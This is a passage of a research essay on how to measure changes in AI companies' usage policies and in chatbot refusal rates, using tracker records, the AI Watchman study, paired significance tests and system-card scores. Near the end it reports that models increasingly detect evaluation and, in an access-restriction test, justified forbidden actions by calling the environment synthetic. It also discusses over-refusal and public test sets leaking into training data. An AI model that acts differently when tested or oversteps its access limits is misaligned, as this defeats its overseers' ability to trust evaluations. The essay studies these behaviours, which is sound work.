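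ConductAtlas's records of Meta's general terms of service are more misleading. On 21 April 2026, it reported that Meta had promised 30 days' notice of changes, allowed consumers to sue in their own countries and dropped a $100 cap on its liability. It ranked this among the top 5% of changes. Two weeks later, it logged 102 revised sentences, many with new British spellings such as "personalised", although the document's effective date was still January 2025. The most likely explanation for both records is that Meta's website had started showing ConductAtlas a version for another region. Then, on 11 May, *Meta Terms of Service* (2026) recorded the removal of 176 sentences, leaving only one. This was almost certainly a failed download, but ConductAtlas wrote in the entry that the change "has been verified and documented".

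A researcher can catch most of these errors by opening the saved page, fetching it again from several countries, and distrusting any change that affects nearly every sentence. Printed dates are not a reliable check. The Ledger found that the video generator Seedance moved its terms' effective date back from April 2026 to June 2025, and that the software company Autodesk moved its date forward with no detectable change to the text.

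Open Terms Archive has a good way to keep fixes to its own software from being mistaken for policy changes. If a tracker has been missing one section of a policy, that section will look new when somebody fixes the extraction. *Technical upgrades* describes how the archive first applies the improved extraction to the last saved page and labels the result as a technical change. The next comparison starts from that corrected version, so it shows only what the company changed.

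### Rules in help pages and regional versions

Some rules are published outside the main policy document. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported that when Anthropic revised its policy in 2025, it put detailed examples of forbidden uses of AI agents in a separate help article. That article, *Using agents according to our usage policy*, bans, for example, reporting people or posts in bulk through a platform's abuse system. The current policy also requires anyone who builds products for minors to follow guidelines in a support article. If a company moved a prohibition into such an article, a comparison of the main text would show a deletion and would miss any later weakening of the rule.

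The choice of documents affects the result. Pandit and colleagues included a linked document only if the terms clearly made it part of the contract. That is sensible for a study of legal obligations, but a study of content policy also needs articles that explain what a rule means, such as the one in which OpenAI defines political campaigning.

Meta's AI terms show how moving a rule can look like deleting it. On 11 May 2026, The Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms* reported that Meta had cut the list of forbidden activities in its global terms from 14 to 8. The six missing items closely followed the European Union's AI Act. They covered scoring people by their social behaviour, predictive policing, scraping facial images to build recognition databases, inferring emotions at work or school, using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion, and live biometric identification for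 the police. Meta had also removed a passage that pointed to separate terms for Britain, Brazil and Europe. The Ledger said it had not yet checked those regional terms.

*Vol26, Issue 12 Smaller Changes*, the newsletter's next issue, reports that Meta had split its AI terms into four regional versions and put six AI Act prohibitions into its global acceptable-use policy. The newsletter names three of the six, and all three were on the list of deletions. Meta therefore seems to have moved the rules rather than dropped them. This is not conclusive because both reports come from the same small tracker, and the second doesn't give the new wording or state whether the acceptable-use policy applies to everyone the old terms covered. On the fixed-list measure, predictive policing with Meta AI should stay "forbidden", with a question mark, until somebody compares the old and new clauses.

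### Private contracts and internal guidelines

Comparing published policies can't detect changes in private contracts. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for government customers, so a score of "forbidden" means only that the published policy forbids the use. OpenAI's November 2025 terms barred national security and intelligence work without the company's approval. This rule counts as conditional, but Davidson and colleagues found no link to a process for requesting approval, so an outsider can't tell how hard approval is to get or whether it later became easier.

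Changes to internal guidelines are even harder to measure, because outsiders usually don't know that the guidelines exist. The Meta document that allowed romantic conversations with children became public only through a leak. Researchers can at least record the uses for which a company admits making exceptions, and ask former employees or check court filings about the rest. They can also send the model the same requests before and after an update and compare the replies.

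## Measuring change in model behaviour

In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 declined to repeat 3.9% of a fixed set of Wikipedia pages, while the newer GPT-5 declined 1.2%. Most of this gap came from refusals that cited the length of the page, which made up about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals but only about 5% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, each model declined a little over 1%, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI loosened its rules considerably between the two models.

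A refusal rate is the share of a fixed set of requests that a model declines. It is easy to calculate, but finding out why it changed requires repeating the test carefully and reading the replies closely.

### How to repeat a test

A researcher starts by choosing the exact wording of each request and keeping it the same in every test. "Write a love scene" and "Write a love scene for chapter nine of my novel" may get different replies, because OpenAI's rules make an exception for artistic contexts. If the wording changed between tests, the difference in replies could be mistaken for a policy change.

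The researcher then records which version of the model replied and under what settings, since different versions can share a name. In August 2026 OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while its coding tool Codex kept using July versions with the same names. The system card for the August release, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports the results of safety tests that OpenAI ran at the lowest reasoning effort available to users. An outsider who ran the same tests at high effort might get different scores.

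Researchers need to collect several replies to each request, because a model's replies vary partly at random. If a model refuses a request half the time and its developer never changes it, a researcher who sends the request once in May and once in June will get one refusal and one answer half the time. A shift from 10 refusals in 20 replies to 18 in 20 would be much harder to attribute to chance.

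The researcher also needs a rule for classing replies, preferably written before any come in. "Answered" and "refused" are too coarse. If a user asks for a speech attacking a mayor's housing record, the model might:

- write the whole speech
- write it and mention that it left out an accusation
- leave out the accusation without mentioning it
- decline

The third reply is a non-explicit refusal, and a count of apologies would miss it.

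Finally, the researcher compares the model's responses to each request over time, as well as the total number of refusals. A model that starts answering 50 requests and stops answering 50 others has the same refusal rate as before.

### AI Watchman

The fullest public example of such a test is AI Watchman, a monitoring system available online. Dai, Lurie and colleagues describe it in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. For these 421 topics they collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages and kept one fixed revision of each, so later edits could not affect the results. They chose Wikipedia for its neutral tone, so a refusal should usually be a response to the subject rather than the wording.

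Every two weeks the system sent each page to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the chat model of the Chinese company DeepSeek, using the prompt "repeat after me:" followed by the page's text. It also sent the DeepSeek model a Chinese translation of each page. Once a week it sent all the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter that flags text for violence, sexual content and other categories.

| System | Pages refused or flagged | Same, for sensitive Chinese topics | Pages with mixed results over time |
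|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 173 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 62 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% | 92 |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 31.4% | 7 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | 3 |

DeepSeek's refusals cluster on the subjects one would expect from Chinese law and hardly vary between rounds, as a deliberate rule would produce. GPT-4.1 is much less consistent. It gave mixed results on 173 pages, more than the 120 or so it refused in a typical round, so a single new refusal is weak evidence of a change in its behaviour.

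About four-fifths of the moderation endpoint's flags were for violence. These flags covered biographical text about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, as well as many pages on television police dramas.

### Two changes that OpenAI did not announce

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to outside pressure over the war in Gaza. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such increase, which makes a company-wide rule unlikely, though OpenAI could have been testing a change on one model. The sample was also small. The researchers kept at most ten pages per topic, so the rise amounts to four pages at most.

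In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%. The increase came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and in its refusals the model mentioned dangerous procedural details and dosages. About a week later, GPT-4.1's rate on the same subject reached 30%.

The evidence on abortion is better because the researchers reran some of the prompts 100 times each. The page "Abortion" got 88 explicit refusals and 12 non-explicit ones. "History of abortion" got 100 refusals, and "Skilled worker", a control, got none. The most informative page was "Anti-abortion movements", which GPT-4.1 had never refused in the regular rounds but refused in 75 of the 100 reruns. If the model had always refused that page 75% of the time, the chance of even three rounds in a row without a refusal would have been less than 2%. The researchers conclude that refusals on abortion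 probably increased, and that seems right for GPT-4.1.

The cause of the increase is unclear. The Texas legislature passed a bill on 3 September that lets private citizens sue people who distribute abortion medication, and Dai and colleagues raise a possible connection but call it speculation. The dates are imprecise, because a round takes about ten days and the system stamps every reply with the date its batch finished. Some replies dated 2 September may therefore be from late August. The timing could also be a coincidence. AI Watchman tracks 52 categories on several systems, so in most rounds some category will jump, and in most weeks the news will contain something that seems to explain it.

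### What the refusal rates miss

In its first round, GPT-4.1 refused 166 times, citing length in 103 of those cases. From 15 August the researchers cut any page refused for length to its first 19,000 characters and tried again, but many of the shortened pages were still refused for length. Length may not be the real reason. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, citing its "extraordinary length", yet it repeated something longer in more than 380 cases.

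If those refusals were due to length, OpenAI barely loosened anything between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, at least on this test. If some were due to content, it loosened somewhat more. The simplest way to find out would be to send 200-word passages, so that length could not be the reason for a refusal. Refusal rates from before and after mid-August are also not directly comparable, because the retries introduced then can lower a model's rate even if the model stays the same.

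AI Watchman identifies refusals mainly by searching for error codes and set phrases such as "I can't repeat". The researchers compiled the phrases by reading each model's first round of replies, and GPT-5 needed an almost entirely new list. If an update led a model to write "I'd rather summarize this one", the recorded refusal rate would fall until someone noticed the new wording. The system can also overcount refusals, because it marks any GPT-4.1 reply containing "I'm sorry, but" as a refusal, which would include a faithful copy of a page that quotes a politician's apology.

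AI Watchman's refusal rate excludes non-explicit refusals. For example, DeepSeek refused to repeat the Wikipedia page on Taiwan in February 2025. In April it replied with a different text, which called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman would count only the first reply as a refusal, so the rate would fall, although the user did not receive the requested text either time and was arguably worse off the second time.

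OpenAI deliberately moved in this direction by training GPT-5 with a method it calls "safe-completions", which encourages the model to give whatever help the rules allow instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal. GPT-5 often offered a summary, removed graphic passages or stopped partway through a page and asked whether to continue. Many of these replies are more useful than a flat refusal, and some make clear what was omitted. But they make explicit refusals a worse measure of what a model withholds, at the point when the newer model replaces the older one.

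Dai and colleagues built classifiers to find such replies but left them out of the regular system because checking the results by hand took too long. The correct answer to "repeat after me" is the text of the page, so it may be easier to have software compare each reply with that text and list every missing sentence.

However, a repetition test is little use for measuring changes in how models handle erotica or political persuasion. The pages contain almost none of either, and repeating a text is different from composing one. OpenAI's rules on explicit material are looser for text that the user supplies, so a model could repeat an entire erotic novel both before and after OpenAI changed its rule on writing one. Measuring that change would require a set of writing requests graded by explicitness, from a first kiss to a fully explicit scene. For persuasion, the requests could range from a stump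 speech to a letter that exploits one voter's fears.

### Testing paired results

Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 requests to an old and a new version of a model and gets these invented results:

| | New version answers | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version answered | 815 | 25 |
| Old version refused | 60 | 100 |

The refusal rate has fallen from 16% to 12.5%. McNemar's test shows whether random variation could easily explain the difference. It ignores the 915 requests with the same result both times and uses only those that changed:

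χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of requests newly answered and c is the number newly refused. With b = 60 and c = 25, the result is 35² / 85, or about 14.4. If the update had made no difference, each of the 85 changes would have been equally likely to go either way. A result above 3.84 would then occur about 5% of the time, and one as high as 14.4 about once in 7,000 times.

Keeping the pairs together makes the test much more sensitive. If the researcher treated 16% and 12.5% as coming from separate samples, even though both versions received the same requests, the result on the same scale would be only about 5.0.

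The formula is unreliable when few items change. If the Israel result was four pages newly refused and none newly answered, the formula gives 4.0, just above the usual threshold. But if changes in either direction were equally likely, all four pages would change the same way one time in eight, so this is weak evidence even before allowing for the other 51 categories. Rerunning the four pages 100 times each, as the researchers did for abortion, would give much better evidence than the formula.

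The test can also miss large changes that cancel each other out. If a model starts answering 40 requests for love stories and stops answering 40 about weapons, the result is zero. Researchers should therefore run the test separately for each subject and choose the subjects in advance.

The number of independent requests matters as well. Twenty replies to one request count as one item, which the researcher can classify by the majority of replies. Ten rewordings of the same question about abortion pills are also close to one item, because a single adjustment by the developer could change the replies to all ten.

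### Three reasons for a falling refusal rate

The χ² test doesn't show whether a model's new answers are good or bad, so neither a low nor a high value can establish whether the company did anything wrong. A refusal rate can fall because the company decided to allow something it used to forbid (a permitted relaxation), because the model stopped declining requests that the rules already allowed (a correction of over-refusal), or because the model now answers requests that the rules still forbid (a safety failure).

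To tell these apart, the researcher looks up each newly answered request in the rules that applied to each version:

| Under the old rules | Under the new rules | A new answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Allowed | A permitted relaxation |
| Allowed | Allowed | A correction of over-refusal |
| Either | Forbidden | A safety failure |

The non-graphic story about two people on a train is a permitted relaxation, because OpenAI changed its example response from a refusal to a story. If a model used to refuse "How do I kill a Python process?" because of the word "kill" and now explains how to stop the program, the change corrects an over-refusal. If a model starts writing letters that exploit a named neighbour's insecurities, the change is a failure, because OpenAI still forbids such letters.

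Of the 60 newly answered requests in the invented example, 38 might be corrections, 15 relaxations and 7 failures. A company that called the model less preachy and a critic who called it less safe would then both be right. The 25 newly refused requests also need sorting, since they could reflect a stricter rule, a new over-refusal or the repair of an old failure.

Some requests will be hard to classify because the rules are vague, such as a novelist's request for an explicit scene. Commentators also disagree about whether a permitted answer is desirable, which measurement cannot settle because it is a judgment about what the rules should be. For example, OpenAI found more sexual and gory output when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and Mowshowitz, in his review *GPT-5.6*, thought this was probably an improvement.

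Testing harmful and harmless requests separately avoids some of the confusion. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford, does this with two of its tests. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, and XSTest includes harmless ones that sound dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reproduces the October 2025 scores, where 1 is best. GPT-5 scored 0.98 on HarmBench and 0.97 on XSTest, while xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.40 on HarmBench and 0.97 on XSTest. GPT-5 therefore handled far more of the harmful requests safely without doing visibly worse on the harmless ones.

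XSTest is no longer very useful for tracking change. All six models with a score got between 0.95 and 0.99, so a company could remove nearly all of its model's remaining over-refusals and gain only a few hundredths. OpenAI's own tests also cover both unsafe and harmless requests. The company reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to unsafe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, which it calls a "Pareto improvement". A single refusal rate across both kinds of request could have gone up or down, depending on the mix.

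### The scores that companies publish

OpenAI's system cards give outsiders another way to compare releases. The main score, "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that do not break the relevant OpenAI policy. In October 2026 several of these scores fell when GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-5.6 Luna as the model for free ChatGPT users:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-6 Luna, October |
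|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, general | 0.836 | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.899 |
| Sexual content, under 18 | 0.888 | 0.962 | 0.984 | 0.904 (reported) |
| Emotional reliance, under 18 | 0.927 | 0.937 | 0.927 | 0.734 |

The first three columns are from the August card. The October scores on general sexual content and emotional reliance are from *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's new card by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The site calls the fall in the under-18 sexual content score significant but gives no figure, so the reported 0.904 is less certain than the rest.

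If 0.904 is right, the share of replies that broke the rules for teenagers rose from 1.6% to 9.6%, a sixfold increase that is easy to overlook because the score fell by only 0.08. On the emotional reliance test, which covers cases where a teenager might come to depend on the chatbot, the share rose by more percentage points, from about 7% to about 27%.

According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI said that the new models are more willing to answer informational questions on sensitive topics, that human reviewers found the violations mostly mild, and that a separate classifier protects minors. The greater willingness can't fully explain the lower score, even if it sounds like a correction of over-refusal, because the score counts only forbidden replies and answering a permitted question doesn't lower it. The new models must also have given more replies that OpenAI's own policy disallows, unless its graders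 made more mistakes than before.

The result also depends on the baseline. GPT-6 Luna is clearly worse on sexual content compared with August, but slightly better on both tests compared with the original GPT-5.5 Instant. Both comparisons are valid, but a company that chose a new baseline for each release could nearly always find one that made the release look good.

OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and test sets change. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna's score on general sexual content is 0.974 in the August card and 0.971 in the comparison published in October. That difference is too small to matter, but there may be a larger change in the section on teenagers. OpenAI titled it "Disallowed Content" in August, but the contents page of *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists it as "Safe Completions". Possibly only the title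 changed, but a careful researcher would check whether the scoring did too.

A change in the rules can raise the score even when the model's replies stay the same, as with compliance scores for the Model Spec. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies contain a mild love scene that the rules forbid, for a score of 0.95. If the company then allows mild love scenes, the same replies score 1.00. Because these scores measure compliance with the current rules, they are good for finding safety failures but nearly useless for showing that a model has become more permissive in ways the rules allow.

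OpenAI's general tests also favour newer models, because OpenAI designed them around cases that its existing models were handling badly. If two models each failed 5% of requests, but different ones, a test made from the first model's failures would score the first model at zero and the second at 100%. The October declines are stronger evidence of a real change because they go against this bias.

Some of the tests also seem very small. The extremism scores in the August card are all 0.943, 0.925 or 0.906, which match 50, 49 and 48 passes out of 53. If the test does have 53 conversations, the drop from 0.943 to 0.906 between the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol is a difference of two conversations, and OpenAI rightly treats it as insignificant.

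Test results may differ from what users experience. GPT-5.6 Sol scored significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm (0.901 versus 0.967), but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on live traffic. Outsiders cannot check this because they have no access to that traffic.

### Retired models, apps and leaked tests

Once a company retires a model, outside researchers can no longer test it. A researcher who thinks of a better request in 2027 can't find out how GPT-4.1 would have answered it in ChatGPT in 2025. The best precaution is to save full replies rather than just scores, and to run the old and new versions side by side while both are available. AI Watchman did this with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in August and September 2025, which made it possible to compare the length of their refusals.

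A company can also change a model without changing its name. DeepSeek's API, for example, offers a general chat model, and the company decides which version that name refers to. Researchers can sometimes identify the version by comparing its replies with saved ones. Dai and colleagues sent the texts from an earlier study of OpenAI's moderation endpoint to an old version that was still available. The results matched those of the earlier study, which allowed them to date that version to July 2024.

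Researchers also need to save published scores. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, changing its descriptions of some tests. OpenAI listed the changes in a change log, which not every company does.

Most repeated tests use the API, whereas most people use an app. Dai and colleagues approximated ChatGPT by counting a page as refused if either the GPT model refused it or the moderation endpoint flagged it. This is reasonable but leaves out the app's system prompt and age settings. OpenAI also runs its own safety tests without the surrounding safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 0.914 on general sexual content means that 8.6% of its replies broke the rules, but ChatGPT has an extra layer to stop graphic erotica. If that layer caught four in five violations, users would see them in 1.7% of these deliberately difficult cases. A weaker filter could double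 that rate without changing the results of any test of the model alone.

When researchers test the app directly, a change to their account can also look like a general change in behaviour. Under OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, ChatGPT automatically moves an account to the teenage version if it seems to belong to someone under 18. A research account that sends unusual questions at odd hours could be reclassified between two rounds of testing, and the researcher would record a sudden tightening of restrictions that applied only to that account. Using several accounts with confirmed ages would reveal the mistake.

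Cost limits how often anyone can repeat a test. One round of AI Watchman cost about $10 for DeepSeek, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Weekly rounds would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year, and repeating every prompt 100 times would raise that above $1 million. A cheaper plan is to rerun only the pages whose results changed, along with an equal number whose results did not. For 60 pages of each kind, 100 GPT-5 replies per page would cost roughly $600 to $800. The unchanged pages are needed because unstable pages are overrepresented among those whose results just changed.

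Finally, a public test can become unreliable if models are trained on it. AI Watchman's pages and prompts are online, and so is XSTest. A developer might train on them deliberately, or they might end up in the training data by accident. The model would then refuse those requests less often but refuse similar ones as often as before. To detect this, a researcher can publish half of the requests and keep the other half private. If refusals fall from 10% to 2% on the public half but only to 9% on the private half, most of the improvement comes from training on the public requests.

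A model may detect that it is being tested even when the requests are kept private. According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI acknowledged in October that its models increasingly detect when it is evaluating them. In one test of whether they respect access restrictions, the models often justified a forbidden action by saying that the environment was synthetic. Three thousand consecutive requests beginning "repeat after me" would also be fairly easy to identify as a test. Sending requests that resemble ordinary use, spread over time and mixed with unrelated ones, takes longer but is more likely to produce the replies that ordinary users get.

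## What pushes companies to loosen or tighten, and how to test it

Comparing policies and repeating tests can show that a company loosened a rule, but not why. Critics usually suspect the motive is money. To test that suspicion, it helps to first work out what a company would do if it cared only about money.

### What a purely profit-seeking company would do

Such a company would loosen a rule when the revenue it gains and keeps exceeds the expected costs it adds:

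new revenue + retained revenue > added expected cost of lawsuits, regulation, lost partners and damaged reputation

An expected cost is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Only the costs added by loosening a rule count, so a company that parents are already suing would include only the extra lawsuits that the looser rule causes.

Suppose a chatbot company charges $200 a year and is considering lifting its ban on explicit fiction for adults. It expects to gain 150,000 subscribers, worth $30 million a year, and to keep 50,000 who would otherwise leave, worth $10 million. It also expects 50,000 worried parents to cancel, at a loss of $10 million. It estimates an added 5% chance of losing a $300 million lawsuit, a 10% chance of $100 million in fines and compliance work, and a 20% chance that a partner cancels a $75 million contract. With each risk weighted by its probability, the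 costs total $50 million and the benefits $40 million, so the company keeps its ban.

Then a rival launches explicit fiction. Some potential subscribers go to the rival, so the company now expects to gain only 100,000. But 200,000 of its existing subscribers will leave if it does nothing. The benefits of loosening rise to $60 million, so loosening now pays, although the feature is as risky as before.

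If the rival's product later causes a scandal, partners and juries may become less forgiving. If that doubles the chances of the lawsuit and the cancelled contract, the expected cost rises to $80 million, and the ban is again the better choice.

| $ million a year | No rival | Rival loosens | Rival has a scandal | No rival, better age checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New subscribers | +30 | +20 | +20 | +30 |
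| Retained subscribers | +10 | +40 | +40 | +10 |
| Lawsuits | −15 | −15 | −30 | −7.5 |
| Regulation | −10 | −10 | −10 | −5 |
| Lost partners | −15 | −15 | −30 | −15 |
| Reputation | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Net gain from loosening | −10 | +10 | −20 | +2.5 |

The last column shows why commercial pressure is hard to separate from better safeguards. If better age checks halve the risk of lawsuits and fines, loosening pays even without a rival. The company could truthfully say that it acted because its age checks had improved, even though it would not have acted without the $40 million.

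No real company knows these probabilities well, and small errors in them would reverse every answer in the table. The model is better at predicting which way an event pushes a company than what the company decides. It also leaves out harm to people who can neither sue nor cancel, such as a voter who receives a misleading letter. Even a company that did the calculation perfectly would therefore allow too much wherever outsiders bear the harm, which is the main reason to worry about commercial pressure.

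Real penalties can be as large as the invented ones. In March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found Meta liable for 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer law and ordered it to pay the maximum penalty of $375 million, according to Fortune (2026). The case was about child safety on Meta's platforms in general, not chatbots specifically. A penalty of that size could bankrupt a start-up, but it is less than Meta's revenue for one day.

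### Users and rivals

Companies readily cite user complaints as a reason for loosening. Anthropic did so when it ended its blanket ban on political content. OpenAI attributed its February 2025 Model Spec partly to external feedback, and had run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Complaints do help identify bad rules, but they come mostly from customers who were refused something they wanted. People who would have received a manipulative letter never learn that a chatbot declined to write it, so companies get no feedback from them about the refusal.

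Business customers can have the same effect. In August 2025 Anthropic limited its requirements for high-risk uses to consumer-facing products, and cited enterprises' growing use of Claude as context. This is unusually direct evidence that a company narrowed a rule where its business was expanding, though Anthropic called the change a clarification.

The best evidence that looser rules can attract users comes from Grok. Interest in its image editing surged on 31 December 2025, after Elon Musk, who controls Grok's developer, xAI, shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the network's highest engagement ever, according to a news article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), though he did not mention the images. The technology newsletter Big Technology reports that daily downloads of the Grok app rose from about 500,000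 in late December to nearly 1 million in early January, and that Grok's market share rose from 12.0% in December to 15.2% in January.

Some of those people may have downloaded Grok because it was in the news, and some may have left within a week. In mid-January, X stopped Grok from making images that undress real people. If those images brought in the new users, Grok's share should have fallen after that, unless those users found another reason to stay.

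The Nation (2026) pointed out that even X's first restriction had a commercial side, because it made the image tool part of an $8 monthly subscription.

OpenAI shelved its plans for erotica less than three months after Grok's growth, rather than loosening its own rules in response. This fits the scandal column of the table but contradicts the simplest explanation, that each company must match the most permissive one. Weak demand was not the reason, since Axios reports that the most popular pornography site had 3.3 billion page views in February 2026, compared with 1.2 billion for Netflix.

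### Investors and advertisers

Investor pressure seems to have contributed to OpenAI's decision to drop its planned adult chatbot. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* and Axios both link the decision to investors' concerns, but no investor has explained the objection publicly.

Investors might object to a feature that makes money because a scandal could cost them far more than the feature earns. OpenAI was valued at $730 billion at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. If a scandal cut that by 1%, investors would lose $7.3 billion, many times what the invented company hoped to earn from explicit fiction. A highly valued company therefore has more reason to avoid risky side projects than a struggling one. Tracey Follows, a futurist, similarly told Axios that the big companies would leave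 this market to smaller, "more entrepreneurial players".

xAI fits this pattern at first. Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI effort is flopping as he rents out data centers* relays a Wall Street Journal account of Musk personally overseeing the design of a "racy" chatbot in summer 2025, while trying to catch up with competitors. The pattern fits less well in 2026. By then xAI belonged to SpaceX, which was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of $1.75 trillion and still offered Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes. So either the pattern is weak or Musk is an exception to it.

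Investors may also push for looser rules. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises potential shareholders to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its most capable models. Those shareholders would have little formal power to object, but a company that needs to raise a lot of money still has to care about its share price. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, the founders' company would hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. An independent trust generally chooses a majority of the board. The law requires Anthropic to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public benefit purpose.

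There is much less evidence about advertisers. OpenAI has shown advertisements in ChatGPT since February 2026, which gives it reasons both to loosen and to tighten its rules. Users who spend more time in the app see more advertisements, which favours permissive and engaging replies, but a brand that sells baby products won't want to appear beside a sex scene. If advertisers influence the rules, the rules should become stricter on subscription levels with advertisements than on those without. A researcher could test this by sending the same requests from both kinds of account. OpenAI dropped erotica the month after the advertisements began, but so much else happened around then that the timing is very weak evidence of advertisers' influence.

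### The Pentagon as a customer

The US government made similar demands of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose" and kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI agreed to terms letting the Department of War use its system for "all lawful purposes", though Tom's Guide quotes the company as adding that use must also follow established safety and oversight protocols.

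After Anthropic refused, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute, and of customers who might delay purchases, drop them or demand extra protections in their contracts. Anthropic would have agreed if it had cared only about revenue from this one customer.

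Even so, Anthropic's refusal may have had commercial benefits elsewhere. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI's deal hurt its public image and reportedly led a senior executive to resign in protest. Anthropic may have expected to gain customers and keep staff by refusing. The comparison shows that a large customer's demand does not by itself determine a company's rules.

### What companies tell investors

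Securities filings are useful because companies can face legal action for misleading investors. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that the company described Grok's Spicy and Unhinged modes as presenting "heightened risks", including reputational harm and non-consensual imagery. SpaceX also warned that it could lose access to some markets because of misuse, and said this had already happened. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), a machine-written summary, puts the company's reserve for possible litigation losses at over $500 million, though Grok's images probably account for only part of it.

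SpaceX therefore knew about the risks and kept the modes, perhaps because it expected the benefits to be larger. The risk section can't confirm this because it covers only the downsides. Companies also list risks because US law requires it and because disclosure helps protect them against later claims, as Satter, Wang and Dastin explained for Reuters. A lawyer will include even a remote risk because leaving it out is more dangerous. The filing is good evidence that SpaceX had identified the danger, but weak evidence of how much the danger influenced its decisions.

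### Other explanations and what they predict

One explanation for loosening is that a company's safeguards have improved. A company that cannot tell a novelist from a 14-year-old has to refuse both, but once it can tell them apart, refusing the novelist protects nobody. If this explains a loosening, we would expect the company to loosen only after the relevant safeguard has passed a test, and only in the subjects that the safeguard covers. OpenAI's handling of erotica partly fits, since its age prediction was still unreliable and it did not launch the feature. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wanted to wait for long-term research. But OpenAI had announced a launch date before its safeguards were good enough, which this explanation doesn't predict. xAI fits even worse, since it allowed the most and had some of the weakest safeguards.

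Correcting over-refusal is the most ordinary explanation and probably accounts for many small changes. Developers write rules before they know what people will ask, and training makes models more cautious than the rules require. A developer with no revenue would fix such mistakes too. If this is the cause, refusals should fall in many subjects at once, including those that bring in no revenue, while models keep refusing harmful requests. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 in almost all of their categories, which included subjects like religion and gun policy. That breadth fits correction better than the pursuit of revenue, although many of GPT-4.1's refusals cited only the length of the page.

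A belief in user freedom can also explain loosening without a profit motive. If over a billion people get information and writing help from a few chatbots, the rules set by the companies behind them restrict expression on a scale that few publishers could. Someone who takes that seriously will think a company needs a strong reason to refuse an adult's lawful request. OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that no idea is "inherently off limits for discussion", provided the model isn't causing significant harm. A company that sincerely believes this should loosen rules even where nobody will pay for it, and should keep them loose when doing so becomes expensive.

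On that test, OpenAI's record is mixed. It dropped erotica under pressure and later restricted everyone's access to answers about past mass attacks. Neither decision proves the belief was insincere, because people can hold a principle and still let other considerations outweigh it. OpenAI also said openly that it has to balance its aims, including maintaining its "license to operate".

Political pressure is the hardest explanation to separate from commercial pressure. A government can punish a company in several ways at once. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its views could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and problems with staff visas. Officials don't need to demand a particular rule if executives can guess what would please the government.

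In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the federal government would contract only for language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". The government enforces this policy through its purchases, so it is partly commercial pressure from a large customer. The policy should most affect companies that want federal contracts, and it should change their rules only on politically disputed subjects, not on other content such as erotica.

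The government's neutrality policy can't have caused OpenAI to embrace "intellectual freedom", because OpenAI did so in February 2025, five months before the policy was announced. The change of administration might have. Anthropic announced looser political rules in August 2025, only weeks after the neutrality policy, but those rules covered whether customers could write campaign material, while the government's policy covered whether a model's own answers lean to one side. Six months later Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, which suggests that pleasing the administration was not its priority.

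| Explanation | When rules should loosen | In which subjects | At which companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | After a rival gains users or a large customer asks | Where people will pay | Those losing customers or with little to lose |
| Better safeguards | After a safeguard passes a test | Where that safeguard works | Those with the best safeguards |
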